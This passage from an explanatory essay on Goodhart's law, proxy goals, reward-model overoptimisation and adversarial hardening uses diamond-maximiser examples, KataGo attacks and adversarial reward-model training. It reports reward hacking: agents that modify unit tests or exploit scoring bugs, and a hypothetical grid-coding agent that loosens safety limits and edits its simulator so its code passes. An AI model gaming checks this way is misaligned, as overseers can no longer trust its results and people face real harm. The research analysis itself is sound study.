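The milder of the two calculations above illustrates regressional Goodhart, in which the metric equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant say this variant is unavoidable with an inexact metric, while *Embedded Agency* describes it as the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule. Both are right in a sense, because Bayes' rule would correct the agent's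 estimate without changing its choice. The agent would expect 3.4 from its winner instead of 6.9, but the same option would still win, because halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged. With the heavy-tailed errors, an agent that knew the error distribution and used Bayes' rule would pass over the option with a score of 100 and pick one with a score slightly above 3. But few designers know how often their agent's concept produces enormous errors.

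In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the world into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. One cause is a model that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve that looks straight over the observed range. Another is a real change in how things work, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. The agent that learned to value sparkle has this problem, because sparkle was a good sign of diamond until the agent came across moissanite. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate, because the system's behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

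In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own actions break the connection between the metric and the goal. A teacher who alters the grades raises the metric without teaching anyone anything. Wind speed may be a good guide to where to build windmills, but enough windmills in one place will slow the wind. The agent that holds a photograph of a diamond in front of its camera is like the teacher, because it raises the metric without obtaining a diamond. Its concept could have been accurate about every picture the camera took without such tampering.

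Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. In the story that gave the cobra effect its name, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the reward. If a diamond maximiser paid suppliers for each stone that passed a heat probe, they would soon learn to make moissanite, which also passes. The suppliers would find false positives even if the maximiser never searched for them.

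Yudkowsky calls a related problem edge instantiation. An agent that looks for the best possible X may settle on an extreme case, which according to *Edge instantiation* may be "a very unnatural instance of X, or not an X at all". Removing the reward for extremes may not prevent this. Suppose that an agent gets a utility of 1 if at least one diamond exists and 0 otherwise. Because the agent maximises expected utility and can never be quite certain that a stone is genuine, it has a reason to keep making stones, and then to guard them. If each stone independently has a 1% chance of being fake, a second raises the probability of success from 99% to 99.99%, and a third to 99.9999%. Yudkowsky suspects that many other patches would leave similar problems, although *Edge instantiation* does not call the problem unsolvable.

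### Goals with something missing

A score can measure diamonds perfectly and still be a bad goal if it leaves out other things that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world by a finite set of attributes. People's utility rises with every attribute, but limited resources mean that no attribute can increase forever unless another falls. A robot maximises a proxy for that utility, a score that depends on only some of the attributes. If the robot reaches a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower a missing attribute further to raise one that the proxy includes.

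One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and the designers reward only a proxy, the sum of revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards those two, utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy is then 10 and can still grow, so the system keeps shifting resources. If no attribute can fall below zero, it stops at 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0, where the proxy reaches its maximum of 14.1. Utility is then also 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

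In this example the damage is limited because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions for unlimited damage. It requires that, for every $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ is compact, meaning closed and limited in extent. Pushing the world far enough in any direction then makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, a robot optimising any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually push utility below any given level, however low, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set is not compact for some $u$, this guarantee fails. Diminishing returns help to ensure compactness. The result assumes that the proxy never changes, that it ignores some attribute completely, and that the robot optimises without limit. With a cruder robot, or a designer who intervened when utility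 reached 20, the recommendation system would have succeeded.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information designers would need to supply to make a proxy safe. They compare two kinds of uninformed agent. A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function would rearrange the world with no regard for what anyone wants. Let $V_0$ be the best expected value for the first kind and $\bar V$ the best for the second, with standard deviation $\bar\sigma$. Marklund and colleagues treat performance below some threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two as catastrophic. To keep a highly capable agent at or above the threshold, a fixed proxy must contain at least

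$$\frac{1}{p}\; D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\Big\|\, \bar V + \tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right)$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with the given probabilities. The number $p$ is the best average chance, over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The factor $1/p$ arises because a safe outcome that the designers describe may turn out to be unattainable, so they need a list of roughly $1/p$ alternatives.

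Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001. The divergence is then about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the designers need at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. If $p$ is one in a trillion, they need at least 500 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic figures to be far larger, because describing a single outcome in full might take terabytes and the list might have millions or billions of entries.

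The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The paper also proves a version in which outcomes form groups of equal value, so that $p$ becomes the chance of reaching some member of a group. It argues that this chance would still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That seems wrong for diamonds. An agent could almost never produce one exact arrangement of every object in a warehouse, but in nearly any environment it could produce some arrangement with plenty of diamonds. If all those arrangements were about equally good, $p$ would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to about 4 bits. The theorem is therefore a serious reason to worry about concepts that generalise badly, but a much weaker reason to worry about ones that generalise well.

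Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent for an electricity grid, whose reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it edits the simulator so that its code still passes. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent taking random actions would be very unlikely to do such harm, because it could hardly get a code change accepted. They also prove that some optimisation can be better than none. Under a mild condition, however few bits the designers can supply, there is some proxy and some limited level of optimisation pressure that together do better than $V_0$. The proof doesn't provide a way to find that level.

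### Does a slightly wrong goal have to end badly?

Yudkowsky draws a much stronger conclusion about human values, that a future shaped by a goal system without detailed inheritance from human morals would "contain almost nothing of worth". Carlsmith, in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, reconstructs the argument from extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong utility function may agree with the true one over a limited range of outcomes. Extreme optimisation searches a much larger range, where the two no longer agree, so the outcome that scores highest on the wrong function should be worth no more, on average, than one picked at random.

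The heavy-tailed errors above behave this way, since the winner of a long search is worth barely more than a random draw, but the normal errors do not. The argument therefore needs a reason to expect the agreement to fail completely, and Carlsmith says its supporters would have to explain much more about when and why this happens. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific. Yudkowsky imagined a future without boredom, without contact with reality or without consciousness, but a utility function could be slightly wrong in many other ways.

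Carlsmith's larger concern is that the argument seems to apply equally to differences between people. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree about most everyday choices, but at the extreme the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would prefer it empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future that repeated one perfect experience forever, which Yudkowsky considers worthless. If every small difference were fatal, nobody could trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves after a book slightly changed their mind. Carlsmith doubts that things are so bad and thinks a great many people would do far better than chance. He also points out that much of the danger comes from imagining a single agent with unchecked power, while people normally live alongside others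 with different values.

When an agent's goal is to make diamonds, the size of an error in its concept of diamond doesn't reliably predict the damage. If the designers decide carbon-14 should not count but the agent's concept includes it, the agent will still make ordinary diamonds, because carbon-14 is rare and hard to collect. But if the concept's only mistake is to include hard amorphous carbon, as Yudkowsky's bond count does, the agent may make no diamonds at all. Each concept wrongly includes a single material, and the outcome depends on how hard that material is to obtain.

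### Searching against a simulated judge

Experiments with language models show where the losses begin in practice. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised too hard against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a simulated judge and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the judge's comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the judge.

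They did this in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores train the language model itself. Gao and colleagues measured optimisation pressure by $d$, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-$n$, that divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for a thousand answers and 10 for 60,000. The judge's score $R$ followed two curves:

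$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. In both curves, the true score rises and then falls. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero, with all the benefit lost, at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data from up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

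Independent normal errors could not have made the true score fall. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the language model moved towards answers unlike those the proxies had been trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which suggests that they were harder to exploit. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak true score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger model did not exploit the proxy any faster.

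The experiment leaves out the heat probe problem because it measures how far a proxy departs from the judge that labelled its data, and that judge is right by definition. If humans had labelled the data, errors in their labels would add to the proxy's own errors. The models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that more capable systems might not follow the same pattern.

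*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the reinforcement learning curve fitted the results of these methods well, although another curve with a single peak fitted about equally well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, evidently because other errors remained for the training to exploit.

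More data helps, but its benefits grow slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-$n$ experiment with newer models, using a judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and found the highest true score the search could reach for each proxy with up to 8,192 answers. That peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxies, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to $M$. Growth in proportion to $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain for those proxies. The pattern persisted after added noise changed about a third of the labels.

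They also derived a theoretical limit. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, no method of using $M$ comparisons can improve the expected reward by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2qM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted divergence from the original model and $q$ is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With $q=1$ and no limit on divergence, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow 5.2. Doubling that second figure would take more than $10^{22}$ comparisons. The derivation assumes, much like Marklund and colleagues' first theorem, that comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third. A reward model that had grasped why people prefer some answers could in principle do better. But the proxies in the experiment were free to generalise, and their results still grew about as slowly as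 the theory predicts.

### When the score comes from a test

Current agents also find false positives outside such controlled experiments. This is called reward hacking. In 2025, for example, METR described models that exploited bugs in scoring code. Marklund and colleagues mention recent reports of agents that improved their benchmark results by modifying unit tests, the automatic checks a program is supposed to pass.

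Tests like these make the fourth premise easier to satisfy than the diamond examples suggest. A false positive only has to score higher than the true instances the agent can find, not every one that could exist. If a programming task is too hard for a model, none of its honest attempts will pass, so any exploit that passes will score higher than all of them. Cheating should therefore be most common on the hardest tasks, where people are also least able to check the work. However, a model may exploit a test without having a mistaken concept of a working program. Such cases show that capable systems find false positives in a score that people wrote, but not whether an agent would do the same with a concept of its own.

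Marklund and colleagues note that most published examples of reward hacking have been harmless, and that designers could usually fix the objective once they knew what was wrong. But each fix removes only the errors that somebody has noticed. Suppose the designers in the first example taught their agent to reject the lookalike that takes 1 unit to make. If the agent could make another lookalike with 2 units, it would make 5,000 of those and still no diamonds.

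## Hardening a concept and what it costs

The designers in that last example could look for the 2-unit lookalike before the agent acts on its concept. Hardening does this systematically. The designers run a search for outcomes that the concept scores high, someone judges which of them are really diamonds, and the designers retrain the concept on the ones it got wrong. Then they search again, because the retrained concept may have new mistakes.

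The loop only has to remove the false positives that are easier to make than a real diamond, because the agent prefers a lookalike only if it gets the same score for less effort. Suppose a diamond takes 100 units of effort, and the concept accepts one kind of lookalike at every level of effort from 1 unit to 1,000. If each round removes only the easiest kind, the designers need about a hundred rounds before the agent makes any diamonds. If a single round corrects the concept in a more general way, such as by making it depend on how the atoms in a crystal are arranged, it may remove hundreds of kinds at once. The amount of work hardening takes therefore depends heavily on how far each correction generalises.

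### Training against the worst case

The best-studied version of the loop deals with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier misjudges them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed the defence, called adversarial training, as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Bigr].$$

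Here $\theta$ stands for the network's numerical settings, $x$ for an example such as a picture, $y$ for its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution the examples come from. The loss $L$ measures how badly the network does on a picture with a given label. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the picture, chosen from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes, such as those that alter each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. For each picture, the attacker first finds the allowed change that makes the loss largest, and training then adjusts $\theta$ to make these worst losses small on average.

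Nobody can try every change in $\mathcal{S}$, so the attacker is usually an algorithm called projected gradient descent. It nudges each pixel in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that exceeds the limit, and repeats. To test this search, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses were all similar, which suggests that changes with a much higher loss are hard to find, though the test could not rule out an isolated one.

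If the loss is small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, then no change in $\mathcal{S}$ can fool the network. The guarantee does not cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$, and in practice it is only as reliable as the attacker's search for changes that raise the loss. Both limits matter more for an agent's concept than for a picture classifier, because an agent that makes diamonds can produce objects that differ more than slightly from the stones in the designers' tray, and its search may be stronger than any the designers ran.

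The formula also assumes that an altered example keeps its original label. A picture of a horse normally still shows a horse after a tiny change to its pixels, so nobody checks the altered picture. But when a search proposes a new material, someone has to examine it to determine the correct label.

### The repairs to KataGo

Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture stones, should be a favourable case for hardening. The rules determine who has won, so judging takes no effort, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers attacked and tried to repair KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo's neural network estimates the chance of winning from a position, and the program then searches ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. The network's estimate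 is in effect a learned concept of a winning position, and a false positive is a lost position that the network scores as a win.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its settings. One of them got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. When the researchers added a rule forbidding such passes, the attacker lost 1,000 games out of 1,000.

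When the researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired program, it found an unrelated weakness. This cyclic attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits. The attacker played Go poorly enough that amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

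KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting some of the training games, 0.08% at first, from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. First, they had KataGo and an attacker take turns training against each other for nine rounds. Second, they built a Go program around a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, in case the convolutional design was at fault. The table gives their results and those of Wang and colleagues.

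| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before the repairs | 4,096 | Original cyclic attacker | 97% |
| KataGo before the repairs | 10 million | Original cyclic attacker | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 32 | Original cyclic attacker | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic attacker, retrained | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | New attacker that uses no ring | 91% |
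| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic attacker, retrained | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Cyclic attacker, retrained | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Cyclic attacker, retrained | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Cyclic attacker, retrained | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | Last attacker of the nine-round series | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | Last attacker of the nine-round series | 42% |
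| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | Cyclic attacker trained separately | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Cyclic attacker, retrained | 78% |

The attackers that beat the repaired versions of KataGo needed between 5% and 26% as much computation as their opponents. The attacker that used no ring got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing.

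The win rates can't be compared as measures of robustness, because the attackers had different budgets and starting points. Still, the repairs helped somewhat. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training did not help it. During the nine rounds, KataGo also learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against whichever attacker it was training on.

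But the corrections generalised poorly. Most of the new attackers built rings again, with a different size, position or filling. A human amateur can answer all of them by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring falls. KataGo seems to have learned about particular rings without learning that rule, so each round removed little more than the lookalike that the last search had found. The cause may be that KataGo trained against too few attacks. It cannot be mistaken labels, since the rules of Go decided every game. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and thought that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

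### Computation and data

In the nine-round experiment, the attackers' training took 18 times as much computation as KataGo's. Searching for errors also takes most of the computation when a model is trained on pictures. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that running the usual ten-step attack on every training picture makes each round of updates take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

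Hardening can also require many more examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple problem with two classes. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers equal to $y\theta^\star$ plus random noise. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the entries of the fixed list $\theta^\star$ are typically of size 1, and the noise in each entry has standard deviation $\sigma$ of around $d^{1/4}$. A learner can estimate $\theta^\star$ from a single labelled example. Every entry of the estimate will be badly off, but the errors largely cancel out on ordinary inputs, and the learner classifies 99% of new examples correctly if the noise is small enough.

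An attacker can stop the errors from cancelling by shifting every entry of the input slightly, by up to $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction does the most harm. The damage grows with $\varepsilon$ times the size of the errors in the estimate. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks these errors to about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so to withstand the attack $n$ has to grow in proportion to $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. For changes large enough to matter, the number of examples needed satisfies

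$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c',$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and the square root of that is about 55.

The need for extra examples depends on the kind of data. If every pixel is close to black or white, a network can first round each one off, which wipes out small changes. Schmidt and colleagues found that the extra need disappeared in a second model, which used data of this kind. Photographs are harder. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, a network they trained to resist attacks classified its training pictures almost perfectly, even under attack. On new pictures it was right 87% of the time, but only 47% under attack, as one would expect if it had seen too few examples.

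Not all the extra examples need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into a part for how often the network's answers are wrong and a part for how easily they change. A network can learn stability from unlabelled pictures, because training only has to reward it for giving a picture and its altered copy the same answer. Designers could use unidentified stones in the same way, which would help against small disturbances but wouldn't teach the concept to reject moissanite, because moissanite is a different material and not a disturbed diamond. More data also doesn't always bring a hardened classifier's error closer to an ordinary one's. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that in some simple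 settings the difference grows with more data before it starts to shrink.

Robustness on CIFAR10 has improved slowly. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 classified 46% of attacked pictures correctly. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%, against a different set of attacks, by training on hundreds of millions of synthetic pictures. They also trained many smaller networks to see how robustness grows with network size and with the amount and quality of data. The resulting formula predicts that robustness levels off near 90%, however much computation is used. Reaching human performance would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time, compared with somewhat over $10^{21}$ operations for their best network. The prediction assumes existing methods, so a better training method could make it obsolete.

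*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023) gave rough odds on such a breakthrough: a 20% chance that researchers solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never do. "Solved" meant only that nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. These are personal guesses, made before researchers showed that ring attacks still worked on KataGo after its developer's repairs.

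### Accuracy on ordinary cases

A hardened concept may also do worse on familiar cases it used to get right. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) constructs an example in which no amount of data can prevent this. If the task is to recognize diamonds, each stone might come with one test result, which is correct 95% of the time, and 10,000 faint clues. Each clue is a number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of $+0.03$ for diamonds and $-0.03$ for everything else. A single clue is nearly worthless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it falls on the correct side of zero more than 99.8% of the time. A classifier trained in the ordinary way will therefore rely on the clues and largely ignore the test.

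An attacker who can shift every number by 0.06 can move the clues from $+0.03$ to $-0.03$, which makes a classifier that relies on them almost always wrong. The same shift barely affects the test result, which is either $+1$ or $-1$.

No classifier can avoid this by combining the test and the clues more cleverly. Suppose a classifier labels 99% of ordinary stones correctly. The test and the clues disagree on about 5% of these stones, and the clues are almost always correct when they do. To keep its error below 1%, the classifier can follow the test in at most a fifth of these disagreements. Under attack the clues are always wrong, so the test disagrees with them on 95% of stones. The classifier again follows the test in at most a fifth of these cases, so it labels at most 19% of the attacked stones correctly. In general, if the test is correct with probability $p$ and the classifier's ordinary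 error is at most $\delta$, its accuracy under attack is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$. A classifier that used only the test would be 95% accurate with or without the attack, but would give up almost five points of ordinary accuracy.

In experiments with real pictures, Tsipras and colleagues similarly found that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when examples were scarce, but lowered it once the network had the full training set. The most robust network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained classified 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR10 pictures correctly, while the best ordinary networks are close to 100%. KataGo also became weaker at ordinary play. After its nine rounds, it lost 66% of games to the version it had started from, with both at 4,096 visits. This decline was probably avoidable, because a perfect Go player would be both strong and impossible to exploit. It was also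 partly a choice, since Tseng and colleagues had knowingly accepted weaker ordinary play by devoting 18% of the games to the attacker.

Researchers still treat the trade-off as unresolved. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes it to shortcuts, features that predict the label in one environment and fail in another. It proposes relying on the features that cause the label, since these still predict it when the environment changes. For diamonds, that would mean using the crystal lattice instead of the sparkle. This helps if one can tell causes from shortcuts, but it mostly changes the goal from accuracy in one environment to accuracy across environments. In the example with the clues, a classifier that dropped every shortcut would still be wrong about one ordinary stone in twenty.

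### What hardened networks learn

One benefit of giving up the faint clues is that the remaining features tend to be ones that people use too. Tsipras and colleagues found that the pixels that most affected a network's loss matched what people see in a picture much more closely in hardened networks than in ordinary ones. Hardened networks also produced clean transitions when the researchers changed pictures from one category to another.

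*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) examines a network's internal representation, the list of numbers into which it converts a picture. In hardened networks this conversion is approximately reversible, so one can reconstruct something like the original picture from the numbers. Increasing a single feature can also change the picture in a recognisable way.

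This matters when an agent searches, for example, for the picture that its network scores highest as a diamond. With an ordinary network, the search may well end in patterns that mean nothing to people, while a hardened network makes it more likely to end in something a person would call a picture of a diamond. But the evidence concerns only appearance, and a photograph of a cut zirconia would also pass for a diamond with both the network and people.

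### Hardened reward models

The same loop can harden reward models, whose errors, as Gao and colleagues found, eventually make further optimisation harmful. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated it, including the judging. They train a language model to attack a reward model $R_1$, with a second reward model $R_2$ for comparison. For an answer that $R_1$ scores above the usual level for that prompt, the attacker earns

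$$R_1 - \lambda R_2,$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight greater than 1. An answer that $R_1$ scores lower earns a much smaller reward. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that $R_1$ rates well and $R_2$ rates very badly.

The attack worked on three of the strongest reward models of the time. Each model scored the attacker's answers higher than ordinary ones, but human judges rated the attacker's answers worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs they checked. One model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third, which had 340 billion parameters, to answers without punctuation.

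To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these answers to its training data, each marked as worse than an ordinary answer. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded. A language model trained against the hardened reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual, though its best score in a test with a simulated judge was only slightly higher. The reward model lost no accuracy on a standard benchmark, scoring 84.0 against 83.3 for an unhardened one, so the trade-off seen with pictures doesn't always appear. The process took about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

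These results are more encouraging than those from Go, but the test was easier. The attacker started from a model with 8 billion parameters, and the researchers stopped when that attack failed. KataGo had also looked secure against the attacks it had trained on. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the results worse, probably because the attacker's answers were too similar. The method looks for answers on which the two reward models disagree, so it also misses any answer that both wrongly rate highly.

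### Cases that people misjudge

Go has a perfect judge, and Bukharin and colleagues trained without one. Designers who harden a concept of diamond would have to rely on people as judges, and a search for the concept's errors leads to cases that people find hard to judge.

Bartoldson and colleagues found this even with horses and aeroplanes. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked pictures. Three members of the team then classified those pictures themselves and averaged about 64% correct. Even if they had made no mistakes on the rest, they would have scored only about 90% overall, close to the level at which the formula predicts networks will stop improving. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed what their labels said. In 39% of these, most of the judges made the same wrong choice as the network. The attack had turned some pictures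 into convincing images of something else, and a network trained on them with their old labels would learn to classify such images wrongly. The study was small, but the team cites other work which found that pictures designed to fool a hardened network fool people more often than those designed to fool an ordinary one.

Hardening brings the learned concept closer to the judge's verdicts, so it helps only as far as those verdicts are right. If the designers judge stones with the heat probe from the earlier example, the hardened concept will exclude cubic zirconia but include moissanite. A more thorough search will remove more of the imitations that the probe can detect, but not moissanite. If moissanite is cheaper to make than diamond, an agent with this concept will make moissanite, and further rounds of hardening will not reveal the error.

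AI judges are cheaper than people but may share the faults of the concept they check. For one of the three reward models, human judges confirmed 83% of the attacks. A language model with 405 billion parameters confirmed only 24%, and Bukharin and colleagues suspected that the attacks may fool such judges too.

In other cases the judge has no right answer to give. For example, the search may propose a diamond made of carbon-14 when the designers haven't decided whether that counts as diamond. If they label it hurriedly to keep the loop running, the agent will treat that decision as part of its goal.

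### Good outcomes that look strange

Another drawback of the automatic labels is that nobody reads the attacker's answers before they go into the training data as bad examples. Bukharin and colleagues justify this by pointing out that answers unlike anything in the training data are usually poor. In a test with a simulated judge, the attacker's answers were worse when the two reward models' scores for them differed more, with a correlation of $-0.70$. Among ordinary answers the correlation was only $-0.05$, so a difference in scores is a sign of low quality only when it is extreme.

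The two reward models could also disagree about an excellent answer of an unfamiliar kind, and the method would mark it as bad. For example, one model of diamonds might recognise the structure of a thin, cloudy film of real diamond grown from gas, while another, trained on gemstones, scored the film very low. A concept hardened on this disagreement would exclude the film and might exclude other unusual diamonds too. The experiments give no sign that such losses were common, but they weren't designed to detect them. Designers who want a conservative concept would accept the loss on purpose.

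### Starting again

Hardening tests a concept against particular searches, so designers have to repeat it when the search gets stronger, and perhaps for each kind of attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites evidence that protecting an image classifier against one kind of change, such as small shifts in brightness, can make it more vulnerable to another, such as rotation. Each time an agent improved its own planning, it would strengthen the search against its concept, and designers would have to strengthen their tests to match.

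A change of ontology undoes more of the work. Suppose the designers have hardened a concept that scores arrangements of atoms, and the agent, like the one in the diamond factory, then starts to represent whole crystals instead. If the designers kept the stones, they can use the old labels to retrain the concept in the new format. But the retrained concept may make different mistakes, so they can't rely on the earlier long search that found no cheap imitations.

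Old mistakes may also return in a new system. The vision-transformer Go program used a new kind of network and learned from its own games, so it might not have shared KataGo's faults. But the original cyclic attacker, which amateurs could beat and which had never trained against this program, still won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits.

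## Does an agent search against its own values?

Hardening is worth doing only if an agent's search works against its concept. The argument that it does assumes that the agent chooses plans by how well their outcomes score under the concept. The AI researcher Alex Turner rejected that assumption in a series of essays in late 2022. He agreed that an agent that maximised an imperfect score would exploit its errors, but he denied that intelligent agents have to choose plans this way, and he argued that people don't.

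### Wanting diamonds and wanting a high rating

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), Turner imagines a mother whose son is neglecting his schoolwork. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as hard work. If he cares about her ratings, he will look for the plan she would rate highest, which may be one that deceives her. To keep him working, she would have to correctly rate every plan he could devise. If he cares about working hard, he gains nothing by deceiving her, because deceiving her wouldn't get any work done.

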